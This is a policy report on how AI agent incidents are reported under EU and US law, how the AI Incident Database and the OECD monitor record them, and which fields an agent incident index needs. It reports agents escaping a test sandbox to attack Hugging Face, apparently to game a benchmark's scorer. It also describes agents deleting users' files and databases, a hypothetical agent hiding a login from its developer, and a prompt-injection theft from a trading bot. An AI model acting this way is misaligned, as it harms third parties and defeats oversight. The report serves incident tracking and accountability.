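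The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly require anyone to report this incident, because the agent harmed nobody and damaged nothing. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so a cautious signatory might report it. But a breach is not itself on the Act's list of serious incidents, and a brief login may not be serious enough for the Code. The duty to report would be clearer if the files contained personal data, because the breach might then infringe a fundamental right.

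The developer might also argue that the AI Act does not apply to the test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a separate exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial developer that planned to sell the model would have trouble relying on this second exclusion.

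The first exclusion is more plausible, but there are good arguments against it. The developer did not intend a real-world test, yet the agent acted on a real company's server. The Code also treats systemic risk management as continuing throughout a model's development. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents in which agents hacked other firms.

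In California, the login alone would not trigger SB 53. The fourth category could apply if the agent had also altered its log to hide the login from the developer, provided the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting period would begin when the developer discovered the incident, five weeks after it happened.

The logistics firm may have its own duty to report under the GDPR if the agent could see personal data. The firm's 72-hour reporting period begins only when it becomes aware of the breach, which may depend on the developer telling it. None of the four AI duties requires the developer to tell the firm.

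| Duty | Case 1: deleted database | Case 2: unauthorised login |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | Uncertain |
| SB 53 | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Probably as in California |
| GDPR | The shop reports, unless risk to people is unlikely | The firm reports if personal data was exposed, unless risk to people is unlikely |

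### Where breach and cybersecurity laws help

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually file a final report within a month. If the agent in the first case had deleted a hospital's appointment system, the hospital would probably have to report the disruption, whatever the cause. The login in the second case probably wouldn't qualify unless it could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage.

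These laws fill part of the gap, but they usually require the report to come from the organisation that suffers the damage, which may know little about the agent. The hospital can say when its appointments disappeared, but not which model version was running or whether the same fault has affected other customers. The authority that receives its report may record the event as an ordinary software failure.

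US state breach laws are less likely to cover deletions. They generally apply when someone acquires personal information without permission, so a company whose agent deleted its customer records might not have to report the loss if nobody copied the records first.

The overlap can also produce several reports about one event. An AI hiring system that exposes applicants' files could lead to separate reports to the AI Office, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority, with different forms and deadlines. The European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025) asked for examples of how these reporting duties interact. A shared incident number would help authorities see that the reports concern the same event.

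### Reports and enforcement up to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed the European Commission on their agents' break-ins before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were still considering whether to follow up formally.

According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), OpenAI sent a formal report about the German wiki, where researchers counted 3,103 agents. But the definition of a serious incident depends on the harm, not the number of agents, and Hennis argues that the events on the wiki do not obviously meet any part of it. The Next Web also notes that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event.

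Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. The Code also gives companies less reason to avoid reporting by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis's explanation is plausible, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which provision OpenAI filed the report under. If companies file reports that the law may not require, the number of reports will be a poor guide to the number of serious incidents.

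According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal incident report on the RubyGems intrusion. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting, so the missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. But OpenAI did report activity on an openly editable wiki and not this intrusion, which suggests that outsiders can infer little from whether a company files a report.

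The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The figure of 30 in press reports refers to this second set, not to safety investigations.

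In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the agent incidents the first test of the Act's enforcement. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had been filing reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

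According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to go beyond requests for information and develop the capacity to check what developers tell it. Without that capacity, the Commission can ask a company how many incidents it has had but can't easily tell whether the answer is complete.

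As far as public accounts show, the Commission had not announced a fine over these incidents by late November. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. The 7% figure in some press coverage is the Act's maximum for the most serious violations, such as using banned AI systems.

The July amendments also let the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance, even before any fine, if the company provides a product built on its own model. This could preserve an agent's logs beyond the usual 30 or 90 days, but only if the AI Office learns of the incident before the company deletes them. The AI Office must also publish its decisions that such a provider broke the rules, so the public may learn about an incident from a decision even if the report stays confidential.

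The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use a records request to find out whether a developer has filed one. Cal OES can share the reports with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined, so a customer may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model.

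## What do existing incident databases record about agents?

Most incident reports that AI laws require stay confidential, so a company that wants to know whether other customers' agents have failed in the same way has to search public incident databases. The main ones cover all kinds of AI, from deepfakes to self-driving cars. They often name the company behind an agent and describe the damage, but they rarely give the agent's exact version, the tools it could use or the permissions it had.

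### Where the cases come from

| Collection | Source of cases | Who sorts them | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public submissions and editors' own research | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | International news | An AI system | Actual harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | About 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026 |
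| AIAAIC Repository | Public events, including submissions | AIAAIC's own team | A public event that causes or could cause harm | Unclear |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID's reports | Language models | Same as the AIID | Limited to the AIID's cases |

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and people are encouraged to send in doubtful cases. An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or writes a new record. Much of the material is journalism, although Atherton and McGregor tell editors to base a new record on a court filing, regulator's notice or company disclosure if a good one is available.

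The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. It held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. Atherton counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), up from 108 from November to January. By mid-November the newest incident was number 1828. The total is probably a little lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

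The OECD's monitor is much larger because software compiles it. It takes articles from Event Registry, a service that groups news stories about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the volume at over 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page mentions 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. An AI system picks out the incidents and hazards, summarizes each one and assigns labels such as industry and type of harm. Every entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, according to its *Event Registry data*, so a jump in the numbers around that date may not reflect a real change in incidents or hazards.

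AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Sidhu and colleagues). The definition therefore excludes failures that a company keeps private.

The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's reports under five schemes and does not collect incidents of its own. It is useful for searching the AIID, but because its incidents all come from there, an incident's appearance in both is not independent confirmation.

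### One break-in, ten entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one entry for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, *Incident 1604* (2026). The OECD's monitor has at least nine entries on the break-in or its aftermath, dated from 21 July to 27 August. One of the fullest is *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July.

| Detail | AIID, Incident 1604 | OECD entry of 25 July |
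|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11 July, inferred from Hugging Face's account | 11 to 13 July |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model | "Advanced GPT models" |
| Exact version | No | No |
| Tools the agents could use | No list, though it names the test and its infrastructure | No |
| Permissions | Only that the agents went beyond the sandbox's intended network limits | Only that the agent escaped its test environment |
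| Autonomy | Tagged "AI agent systems", with no level | Described as autonomous, with no level |
| Who was harmed | OpenAI and Hugging Face | "Business" |

The AIID's record is better. One editor wrote it and linked it to 12 documents: eight news articles, three company statements and a reconstruction by independent researchers. The editor's notes add details with their dates, for example that the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. But the record does not list one victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs whose account the agents compromised, even though two of the linked articles cover victims other than Hugging Face. It also does not link to the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

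The AIID's date also makes Hugging Face's disclosure look faster than it was, at five days after the first action instead of eight.

The OECD's entries on the Hugging Face hack contradict one another. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the hack with cases involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a trial of a new feature that lets OpenAI's coding agent work for days without supervision, but according to OpenAI, it happened during a cybersecurity test. The explanation beneath that entry also states that no harm or incident has occurred.

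One would expect these errors from software that summarises news without checking articles against each other. They also make the monitor's total of 17,600 entries hard to interpret. If other widely covered events produce as many entries, the total represents far fewer events.

The monitor has a label for autonomy, but the OECD applies it unevenly. It gave what sounds like its highest level, "human-out-of-the-loop", to the recommendation systems on Meta's social networks, in an entry about teenagers' mental health. The 25 July entry on OpenAI's agents shows no autonomy label. Even a correct label would leave out most of what an investigator needs. For example, two unsupervised agents could get the same label even if they had access to very different accounts.

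Records of failures in ordinary products have the same gaps. In the AIID's Incident 1671, AI investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. The agent was running in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode, according to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. Other customers need that detail, but it appears only in the description, so nobody can filter the database by it. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers* lists Incident 1672, which involves the same model and a software engineer's production database. A reader can see that the model names match, but not whether the two agents had the same harness version or settings.

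Details missing from the databases often exist elsewhere. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, while AIID editors aim for a description of about 500 characters. A short record is fine for finding a case as long as it links to a longer account, but for most agent incidents nobody has published one. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases rely on voluntary reporting, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning text, which could explain why a prompt injection worked.

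### Why a vulnerability record is a poor fit

Security teams have their own records, and the best known is CVE, a catalogue that lists the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A CVE number gives vendors, customers and researchers a common name for one flaw in one product, so they can check whether they have the affected software and install the fix. A flaw gets a single number whether attackers have never exploited it or have used it against a thousand companies, and the entry need not name any victims.

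An incident record describes an event, with a date and someone affected, so the AIID would generally treat an unexploited flaw such as EchoLeak as an "issue" until someone used it against a real target.

Many agent incidents involve no flaw that a vendor could patch. A CVE entry for the false tip to Philadelphia police would have no affected version to list and no update to recommend. The tip resulted from the instructions Anthropic gave the model and the model's choice of example task, neither of which is a defect in software that other companies have installed.

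Some incidents need both a vulnerability record and an incident record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment through a flaw in a software store. A vulnerability record of that flaw would help other companies that run the same store, but it would not show that agents had looked for a way out or which model those agents were running.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue of ways that models, datasets and AI systems fail, including bias and poor performance as well as security holes. It could therefore hold an entry for a model's tendency to obey instructions in web pages. Such an entry would describe the weakness, but a customer would need another source to learn when it had caused harm and to whom.

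MITRE, a US non-profit that also manages the CVE programme, has run a scheme for sharing AI incidents since 2024. Organisations submit incidents that have affected their own systems, and MITRE shares protected, anonymised data with a community of contributors. This should encourage companies to report attacks they would otherwise keep private. But the scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI systems, so it mainly covers those rather than agents that exceed their task unprompted. The public also can't search what contributors share.

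### Four ways to classify an incident

Labeling incidents in a database helps researchers find similar cases. Sidhu and colleagues describe four main labeling schemes. The last column shows how each might apply to Replit's agent, which deleted a customer's live database in July 2025.

| Scheme | What it answers | Labels | Replit's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What was the system for, how did it work and why did it fail? | System goal, technology and technical cause, each marked "known" or "potential" | Writing software; language model; cause only "potential" |
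| AI Harm Framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | What harm was there, and has it happened yet? | Tangible or intangible, actual or possible, then type of harm | Tangible loss that has occurred |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, was it intentional, and when did it happen? | Entity, intentionality and timing | AI; unintentional; after release |
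| MIT domain taxonomy | What kind of risk is it? | Seven domains with 24 subdomains | Failure of an AI system |

These schemes are meant to answer different questions, so a database can sensibly use several. The AIID hosts all four, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues consider having several schemes less of a problem than having conflicting definitions, because a legal definition, unlike a label, determines what a company must report.

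None of the four was built around an agent's permissions. The intentionality label is also hard to apply to agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took deliberate-looking steps towards the goal of a test, but OpenAI never intended them to attack anyone. An editor could defend either label, so any count of "unintentional" incidents would depend on the editor's choice.

None of the schemes covers the whole database, and Incident 1604 displays no labels from any of them. Human editors may never catch up at the current rate of growth, which is why the MIT tracker uses language models. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers who had read the reports independently. This is the right kind of test, but even a model that always agrees with the experts can only classify what a report contains. If a journalist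 didn't know why an agent deleted a folder, neither the model nor the experts can determine the reason from the report.

A classification scheme can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that one based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". Revising the categories solves this, but makes it harder to compare new records with old ones.

### What news coverage leaves out

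Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the AIID probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It is also likely to miss harms inside private organisations.

The agent records fit this description. The GPT-5.6 Sol deletion in Incident 1671 affected a well-known AI investor. In Incident 1542, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment, although she told it to stop. People like this can get press coverage by describing what happened. If an agent deletes a dentist's emails, the story is unlikely to reach a newspaper, and AIID editors will hear of it only if the dentist submits a public account.

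The amount of coverage also varies widely. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* shows 34 reports for one case, in which Anthropic said a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code for espionage. The OpenClaw incident has one report. Ranking incidents by number of reports would therefore reflect press coverage more than damage.

Counting incidents instead of reports helps only a little. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, Atherton put 11 (about 7%) in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of those concern criminals who used AI as a tool, including a ransomware operator. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, more than the whole agent and cybersecurity group. The Kosovo count is high because reports of faked election videos led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases, not because Kosovo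 had an unusual number of AI failures.

That research preserved cases that might otherwise have stayed unknown abroad, but it also shows how much the figures depend on what an editor decides to look for. Six of the 15 Kosovo incidents date from 2025, and adding them raised that year's total after the year had ended. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the AIID's yearly totals and warns that figures for past years change. A rising line on such a chart could reflect more harm, more AI use, more press interest or more editing, and readers can't tell these apart from the chart alone.

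A single record may also cover many events. One AIID entry from September 2026 concerns 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites.

The databases record even fewer near misses. Journalists rarely hear of a command that a harness blocked, and the AIID's rules exclude most such events, along with proof-of-concept attacks that harm nobody and errors confined to testing. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

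News coverage can even make a vendor look less safe for disclosing incidents. A vendor that publishes every incident it finds will appear in these databases more often than a rival that publishes nothing. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to compare safety by incident counts without usage figures.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage in its monitor into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share is rising, falling or intermittent. This is a more defensible use of the monitor because its data measures media attention.

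### The case for breadth and independence

The AIID and the OECD's monitor can list an incident without the vendor's permission, which is a major advantage when vendors are slow to disclose, as OpenAI was with the German wiki and the Medicare breach. Atherton and McGregor advise editors that a company's statement can be authoritative about what the company did but "self-protective about responsibility". Journalists are more independent but may have only partial access, so the strongest records often combine company statements with news reports.

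A broad database is useful because agent incidents are hard to classify. In one AIID case, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to xAI's Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. This could be classified as a chatbot failure, an agent failure, a prompt injection or a theft. A database limited to uninstructed actions would leave it out, although anyone who gives an agent access to money should know about it. Manifold's ledger of 59 agent incidents is easier to analyse than a broad archive, but only because Manifold has already decided which cases to include.

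The AI Incident Database applies its agent tag only when the evidence shows that a system took consequential action in several steps through tools, permissions or outside systems, whatever the vendor calls the product. If the evidence is insufficient, the incident stays in the database under another tag, and an editor can add the agent tag later.

The AI Incident Database is independent of AI vendors, but other companies have a commercial interest in its data. In *Funding the AIID*, published in January 2026, the Responsible AI Collaborative announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance firms. In return for their support, the firms get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. They sell services to companies worried about AI risk, so they have reason to want both good data and alarming data. The arrangement and the sources behind each record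 are public, so outsiders can check for slant.

The AIID's newest record in mid-November concerned attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch reported that agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs had made the attempts in late October, and the AIID listed the case within weeks. Trajectory had told Epoch that the agents used publicly available models, but Epoch named neither the models nor their developers because it had not verified which were involved. Because the AIID depends on what others report, other customers of those models could not learn from the record that it concerned them.

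## What would each record in an agent incident index contain?

An agent incident index would be a shared list of incidents with comparable fields, which companies could search by model version, tool or permission. Three published forms for reporting AI incidents already provide much of the structure, but none has a field for the permissions an agent had, the limit it crossed or the actions that needed a person's approval.

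### Three reporting forms

The OECD wants its form to be a common standard, so that countries can compare reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AIID and the OECD's portal of product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The product's name, its version and the date are optional.

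Dixon and Frase (2025) wrote their list of components in *AI Incidents*, a CSET brief, mainly for compulsory reporting. They compared AI incident databases with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their list covers the harm and its severity in detail, and includes the safeguards already in place. It would also require companies to submit a system card, a model card and a datasheet describing the training data.

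Sidhu and colleagues drafted a template for reports to an outside body, and based it on five principles:

- **Iterative:** reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and an incident number links them.
- **Pragmatic:** the initial report covers only what a reporter can reasonably know by then.
- **Epistemically transparent:** reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown.
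- **Unambiguous:** questions have precise wording and suggest factors to consider.
- **Analysable:** software can read the reports, so researchers can add finer categories later.

| Information | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number and report stage | No | No | Yes |
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start and end | Start, detection and end, with certainty |
| Product | Name and version, optional | Through system and model cards | Model name and version, mandatory |
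| Tools | No | No | Optional free text |
| Permissions | No | No | No |
| Task | Type of task, from a list | Purpose of the system | Intended and actual use |
| Limit the agent crossed | No | No | No |
| Human control | One of four autonomy levels | Whether people could challenge or opt out of the output | Autonomy level, in optional free text |
| People affected | Type of group | Details, including whether they used the system | Description, with numbers of users and non-users |
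| How someone detected it | No | No | Date only |
| Cause | Link to the AI system, with optional detail | Technical and other factors | Suspected factors |
| Remedy | Actions taken, optional | Incident response | No |

Suppose the fictional software company whose agent made a storage folder public reported the incident on the OECD's form. It could choose "high-action autonomy", meaning that no person supervised each step. That label would not show that the agent could share files and create access keys without approval, which another company would need to know to check its own settings.

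CSET's list would produce more technical documents, but they might describe the model rather than the agent. Few agent products have their own card, so the company would probably attach the model's card, which doesn't cover the vendor's harness or the permissions the company granted. A voluntary index also couldn't compel vendors to write cards for their agents.

The template by Sidhu and colleagues is the best starting point because it handles uncertainty and later corrections. But none of the eight intended uses it lists, such as facial recognition and medical diagnosis, fits an agent that repairs backups, so the company would have to choose "Other". The template also has no place to record that the company disabled the access key or tested new controls before restarting.

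All three forms cover AI in general, so these omissions are understandable. Perset and colleagues expect that other reporting schemes may make more of the criteria mandatory. An index could therefore keep the OECD's harm categories and the template's treatment of dates, and add fields specific to agents.

### A minimum record

The proposed record below has 12 fields. The public part would let other companies check whether an incident concerns them. The restricted part would go to investigators and, where relevant, to the affected organisations. Complete activity logs would stay with the vendor or deployer.

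| Field | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable identifier | Incident number, links to related records | Vendor's case and session numbers |
| 2. Report stage | Initial, follow-up or final, with dated changes | None |
| 3. Dates | First action, detection, containment, notice to those affected and disclosure, each with its certainty | Exact times |
| 4. Model, harness and version | Names and versions, or a consistent label for an unreleased model | System prompt and harness code |
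| 5. Tools and permissions | Types of tool, and whether the agent could read, change, send or pay | Account names and internal addresses |
| 6. Task and boundary | Short account of the task and the limit crossed | Full prompt |
| 7. Approval settings | Actions that needed approval, and whether these were the defaults | Names of approvers |
| 8. Effects on third parties | Number and type of those affected, the harm, and whether they know | Names and contact details, unless they agree to publication |
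| 9. Detection and containment | Who noticed, by what means, and what stopped the agent | Details of monitors that an attacker could evade |
| 10. Cause and confidence | Likely causes, confidence in each, and who reached the conclusion | Underlying evidence, unfixed flaws |
| 11. Remedy | Each change, and whether it is planned, complete or tested | Details of remaining weaknesses |
| 12. Safety documentation | Archived copy of what applied on the day | Unpublished test results |

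A stable identifier lets a vendor, a customer and a regulator confirm they are discussing the same event, as a CVE number does for a software flaw. Jack Nelson of Ivanti told IT Brew that CVE disclosures were an imperfect but decent guide to what disclosures about agents should achieve.

An incident's record number should stay the same when the facts change. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and added updates to the same page on 29 July and 26 August. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company also changed its description of the incident, reporting limited use of four accounts on outside services and saying its Astra model was not involved. He considers such changes a problem only if a company makes them silently. Dated corrections show what the company knew at each point.

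Each record needs several dates because delays can occur at different stages. A single "end date" is particularly ambiguous for incidents involving agents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template doesn't define the term, so it could mean the date the vendor fixed the system or the date the harm stopped. In the fictional case, the agent stopped on Monday, but the two customers could keep the wrong files for weeks.

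Start dates can also be uncertain. OpenAI says that the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The record should date the incident from the first action in the break-in and link to any earlier activity. Otherwise, a vendor that traces a problem to its origin will appear to have taken longer to disclose it.

Customers need the model and harness versions to tell whether they are running the product that failed, but few public accounts give even the exact model version. Outsiders can't reliably identify the harness either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* quotes Hugging Face's early description of the intruder as apparently built on a security research harness. This was a good inference, but customers would still need the version number.

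The same model can be harmless in one company and destructive in another, partly because its tools, permissions and approval settings differ. Recording these in structured fields would let a company find every incident that occurred with approval turned off.

The Eurasia Review opinion piece also calls for records of the agent's original assignment, its tools and whatever it did beyond the assignment. Each record should say whether the operator had stated the limit the agent crossed. A clearer instruction might prevent a repeat if the limit was unstated, but if the agent broke an explicit rule, the operator probably needs a technical control.

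Each record should have a separate field for affected outsiders because they may not have agreed to the vendor's terms or even know that an agent reached them. Dixon and Frase recommend recording whether the people affected used the system. The index should also record whether anyone has told them about the incident, so that a vendor can't close a case while a victim is still using a password they don't know was stolen.

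The detection field would help companies decide which safeguards to buy or build. It should also have space to record unexpected obstacles, so that other victims can learn about them before they need help. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face first used leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked work on malware and incident response, so it switched to another model, GLM.

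Each record should separate what the agent did from theories about why it did it. It should also rate confidence in each proposed cause, because early explanations are often wrong and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A remedy should count as tested only after the operator has shown that the new controls stop a comparable failure, since a week without another incident after a restart may be luck.

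Finally, each record would contain an archived copy of the safety documentation to show what the vendor had told customers before the incident. Vendors revise products and cards at different times, so a link to the current page wouldn't show this.

Completing the whole record on the first day would be hard for a small company. Dixon and Frase warn that sophisticated forms discourage reporting, and the Eurasia Review piece raises a similar concern about standards that only the largest laboratories can meet. An initial report could require only the product and version, the approximate dates, what the agent did, whether it has stopped and who might be affected. The reporter could mark the other fields "unknown" and return to them later.

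Vendors could also use restricted fields to hide embarrassing facts. If a value exists but is not public, the public record should therefore list it as "withheld", with a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. The review date is needed because a security flaw may have to stay secret for two weeks, but its existence rarely has to stay secret for two years.

### The Hugging Face incident as a record

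The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good test case because no agent incident has a fuller public record. The name of the test comes from Fortune (2026), its conditions from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the remedies from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. "None found" means the same as in the AI Agent Index, so it does not show that OpenAI lacks the information.

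| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | No shared number; AIID Incident 1604 | AIID |
| 2. Report stage | Initial: 21 July. Follow-up: 29 July. Findings: 26 August | OpenAI |
| 3. First action | 8 July (known) | OpenAI |
| 3. Detection | Hugging Face: week of 13 July (estimated). OpenAI: 19–20 July (known) | Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| 3. Containment | About 13 July at Hugging Face (estimated) | OECD |
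| 3. Notice and disclosure | OpenAI told Hugging Face: 20 July (known). First public report: 16 July (known) | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| 4. Model | GPT-5.6 Sol; internal research model, name withheld | OpenAI |
| 4. Harness | Security research harness (estimated) | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| 4. Versions | None found | |
| 5. Tools | None found | |
| 5. Permissions | No internet access intended; reduced safeguards | OpenAI |
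| 6. Task | ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark; prompt withheld | Fortune |
| 6. Boundary | Isolation from the internet; other organisations' systems | OpenAI |
| 7. Approval settings | None found | |
| 8. Hugging Face | Access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials; no evidence of tampering with public models | Hugging Face |
| 8. Other third parties | Four accounts on outside services | Dubach |
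| 8. Customer and partner data | Unknown on 16 July; later value none found | Hugging Face |
| 9. Detected by | Hugging Face, largely with AI tools | Hugging Face |
| 9. Stopped by | None found | |
| 10. Technical cause | Two code-execution flaws in Hugging Face's data pipeline (known) | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| 10. Reason for the attack | Disputed: to find test answers, or to satisfy the scorer | OpenAI; METR and Redwood |
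| 11. Remedy | Network restrictions, confined execution, security testing, monitoring, alignment training, central incident response | OpenAI |
| 11. Completed and tested | None found | |
| 12. Safety documentation | None found for the research model or the test configuration | |

Most of the blank fields are specific to agents or their safeguards. The public accounts describe the victim, the route into its systems and the sequence of events well. They give much less of the information another developer would need to compare its own test environment with OpenAI's.

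The index should add "withheld" and "not applicable" to the template's choices of known, estimated and unknown, because a blank doesn't show readers why a value is missing. For example, if nobody approved individual actions during an automated test, the right value for approval settings is "not applicable".

The disputed cause also needs two entries. If an editor had to choose one, the record would hide a disagreement that affects the repair.

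Containment is also hard to record as a single value. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked some credentials by the time OpenAI asked it to, but this doesn't establish which step ended the agents' access.

### Which events should get a record?

An event should qualify if it meets three conditions:

- An AI system chose and carried out at least one action through a tool.
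- The action went beyond or against what its operator or user wanted.
- The action harmed someone or something, or could have done so in the circumstances.

The index would include agent failures regardless of what triggered them, and would label those caused by prompt injection. The trading bot that transferred tokens after receiving a prompt in Morse code would qualify. If a criminal uses an agent to write ransomware and the agent does what the criminal wants, the case is important but belongs in a broader database, because it is misuse of a working product.

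This scope is close to the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have. But an index needs to record harm and near misses separately, or a vendor that reports every near miss will look as if it has harmed more people.

Dixon and Frase distinguish near misses from hazards, while the OECD combines them. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. A hazard is an unsafe condition that exists before any such event, like a flaw in the car's software. For agents, a harness that lets any web page trigger payments is a hazard. If a page triggers a payment and the bank rejects it, that is a near miss.

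Near misses could overwhelm the index, because a harness may block thousands of commands a day. A near miss should therefore need its own record only if chance, a person, an outside organisation or the last working safeguard prevented harm. Vendors could report other blocked actions as monthly totals.

For example, suppose an agent tries to delete a live database, the harness blocks the command, and the agent's account has no permission to delete it anyway. The vendor would add one to its monthly total. If the account did have permission, the harness was the last safeguard, and the event should get its own record.

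This rule depends on the vendor's judgement about which safeguards would have worked, so a vendor could claim that another safeguard always remained. Reviewers could compare the vendor's monthly totals with its individual records and ask questions if, for example, it blocked 50,000 deletions but reported no near misses.

### Merging duplicates

A practical rule is to record incidents separately for each operator. All connected actions by one operator's agents go in one record, which lists each organisation affected. The UK AI Security Institute's 19 actions would therefore remain one incident.

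If one faulty update deletes files at 1,000 customers, the index would record 1,000 incidents with the same fault number, because each customer operates its own agent. The vendor could submit them together instead of filling in 1,000 forms. The index should display both counts, as in "1,000 incidents, one fault".

Similar timing isn't enough to link two incidents. Dubach reports that OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. An index that had merged them on suspicion would have had to split them again. When editors merge duplicates, the retired record's number should redirect to the surviving record so that links in old reports keep working.

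### How severe was it?

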